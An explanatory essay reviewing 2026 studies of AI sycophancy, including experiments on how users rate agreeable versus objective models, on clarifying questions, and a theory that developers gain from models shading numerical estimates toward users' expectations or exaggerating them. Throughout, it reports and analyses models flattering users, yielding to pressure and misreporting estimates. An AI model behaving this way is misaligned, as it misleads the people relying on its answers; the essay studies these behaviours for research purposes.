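In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, in a setting closer to everyday work. They compared the default model with three versions given different instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. On standard tests, they measured how often each version was still right after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and how often it accepted the user's framing of a situation without questioning it. Then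 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Right after pressure (%) | Accepted the user's framing (%) | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9 | 20.3 | – | – |
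| Default | 59.6 | 50.5 | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7 | 58.8 | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7 | 71.6 | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The default version earned as much approval as either sycophantic one, so a developer had nothing to gain from more flattery. But the objective version, which questioned the user's framing much more often, got clearly lower ratings than the default. With these incentives, developers would keep a model about as agreeable as it already is.

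Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, so it is unclear which people disliked. The large gap in respect suggests that manner mattered. If so, developers might be able to keep the challenges without making people dislike the model. People talked no less to the objective version, averaging 3.6 exchanges per discussion compared with 3.4 for the default.

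In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better. People are unlikely to seriously misunderstand the goal of a complaint about headphones. A fairer test would use tasks where accepting the user's framing leads to a serious mistake, and would collect ratings again after people discovered it.

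### How people react to being asked

Being asked a question is different from being disagreed with, and people seem to like being asked. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before recommending a plan, such as whether the user would install the lock or have someone else do it. The people who were asked questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt it understood their needs better.

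They also checked its work less, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not been asked anything. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of every three recommendations, such as a two-week delivery time when the lock had to be installed within one week. The table shows how often people accepted a recommendation without asking for changes.

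| Recommendation | No questions (%) | Two questions first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 61 | 76 |
| With a mistake | 39 | 52 |
| Mistake in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60 |
| Mistake in a part it had not asked about | – | 43 |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people's answers to the questions made the recommendations fit their preferences better. But people were most likely to miss a mistake in the part they had just discussed. If a model asks the pump company which languages it needs, the team may check the languages less carefully. The 43 percent figure is close to the 39 percent for people who got no questions, so there is little sign that the question would also make the team less likely to wonder about the manual's readers.

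This is encouraging for developers who want their models to ask more, but the questions were easy to like. The researchers had selected the best 18 of 54 candidates, each had two ready-made answers, and none suggested that the user's plan was a mistake. Everyone in the question group got two questions per decision, so the experiment didn't test how many questions people will tolerate. The limit probably depends on how much effort the questions take to answer. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which poor clarifying questions made people's searches worse, and other work in which questions raised trust but took more mental effort.

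All these ratings come from the person talking to the model. At the pump company, the product team might dislike a question that ends its project, even if it would save the company $20,000. Businesses that pay for an assistant may therefore value questions that their staff would rate badly. An experiment could test this by having managers, who see the outcome, choose which assistant their teams will use.

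### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Most explanations of sycophancy assume that raters reward agreement during training or that users reward it afterwards. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, prove that a company could have a reason to build a sycophantic model even if nobody rewarded agreement.

Their theory concerns numerical estimates. Suppose the product team expects a translation to cut support calls from abroad by 40 percent. The assistant's developer has advertised how well the assistant does at mathematics. The team doesn't know whether it is equally reliable about manuals, but the developer wants them to believe it is. During training, the developer sets a policy for how the assistant turns its evidence into answers, and users know this policy. They model all uncertainty with normal distributions (bell curves).

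An honest answer is a compromise between the user's expectation and the model's evidence:

honest answer = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

Here β is the model's reliability on the topic, between 0 and 1. If the evidence points to no reduction in calls, a model with a β of 0.3 should answer 40 + 0.3 × (0 − 40), or 28 percent. A model with an advertised β of 0.97 would answer about 1 percent. More reliable models give answers further from 40 percent, so a developer that wants a weak model to look reliable should make it exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

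Checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. With these two values of β, the developer's best policy gives answers that are 1.8 times as far from the user's expectation as honest answers if nobody checks, 1.19 times as far if users check a random quarter of answers, and 1.06 times as far if they check every answer.

The result changes if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. This can be sensible, for example if employees get blamed only for errors that led them to depart from the existing plan. A check tends to hurt the weaker model even when its answer was honest, because its answers are usually further from the truth than its advertised reliability suggests. Its developer can therefore gain by keeping answers close to what users already think, because users check those answers less often.

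When the advertised reliability is almost perfect, the developer's best policy is to minimise

chance of a check × (u² + s²)

where u is the typical error of an honest answer and s is how far the reported answer is from the honest one. Suppose u is 25 points. The team checks 20 percent of answers that match its expectation, and the chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of surprise.

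| Reported cut in calls | Chance of a check | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 percent (honest) | 26% | 0.26 × 625 = 162.5 |
| 36 percent | 22% | 0.22 × (625 + 64) = 151.6 |
| 40 percent (the team's own view) | 20% | 0.20 × (625 + 144) = 153.8 |

The developer does best if the model answers about 36 percent, which is much closer to the team's view than the evidence justifies. Cheng and Reshidi's own example uses β values of 0.3 and 0.97 and a checking rate that rises from zero to a quarter. In that example, the best policy moves about 85 percent of answers towards the user's expectation and exaggerates the rest.

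If they are right, removing approval from training would help less than developers might hope. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would cancel a learned preference for agreement but leave this incentive in place. More checking wouldn't make honesty the best strategy either, since checking everything equally brings back exaggeration. In the theory, sycophancy fades when the model becomes nearly as reliable on a topic as its developer advertises. Publishing the model's reliability on each topic should also weaken the incentive, which depends on users not knowing how good the model is in their own field.

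The theory shows that such an incentive can exist, but not that it shapes real models. It assumes that users know the developer's policy and update their beliefs perfectly, and that the developer cares only about looking reliable. Cheng and Reshidi assume the pattern of checking rather than measure it. Still, something similar could happen without any plan. If raters look more closely at surprising replies, they will find more of the mistakes in them, and a reward model could learn to score surprising replies lower.

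Naive questions may partly avoid this problem. "Does anyone read the manual?" contains no estimate that a check could prove wrong, so an unsure model risks less by asking it than by predicting that the translation will fail.

### What developers say they want

Developers' written aims favor naive questions much more than these incentives do. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to avoid sycophancy and to be honest with people "even if it's not what they want to hear". They reject "naive instruction-following" as a definition of helpfulness. They want the model to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they list asking "clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make a model annoying.

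The vendor request isn't ambiguous, so the passage on final goals is a better basis for asking who reads the manual than the passage on clarification. Under the final goals passage, a model should consider the deeper purpose behind a request, for example by pointing out other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix. Under another passage, a model that disagrees with how a user wants something done can voice its concerns but should then respect the user's decision. In the pump company's case, Claude would mention the readers once and, if the team still wanted a translation, recommend a vendor.

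The duty of honesty supports raising such questions less than it seems to, because the constitution rules out lies and active deception but allows the model to keep its opinions to itself. A model that doubted the translation but compared the two bids without saying so might not break that rule, although it would neglect the team's final goal.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, includes honesty and transparency among its principles and, according to OpenAI, "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. OpenAI considered agreement with the Model Spec, among other things, when it set rewards for training the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and staff who knew the document well tried the model before release. The released version was still sycophantic. OpenAI sensibly concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough" without strong tests of whether models meet them.

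In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini by default sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. It questioned users' framing far more often when instructed to be objective, so it was able to do better than its default.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short on asking questions in VagueBench, where it rarely asked about even the vaguest requests.
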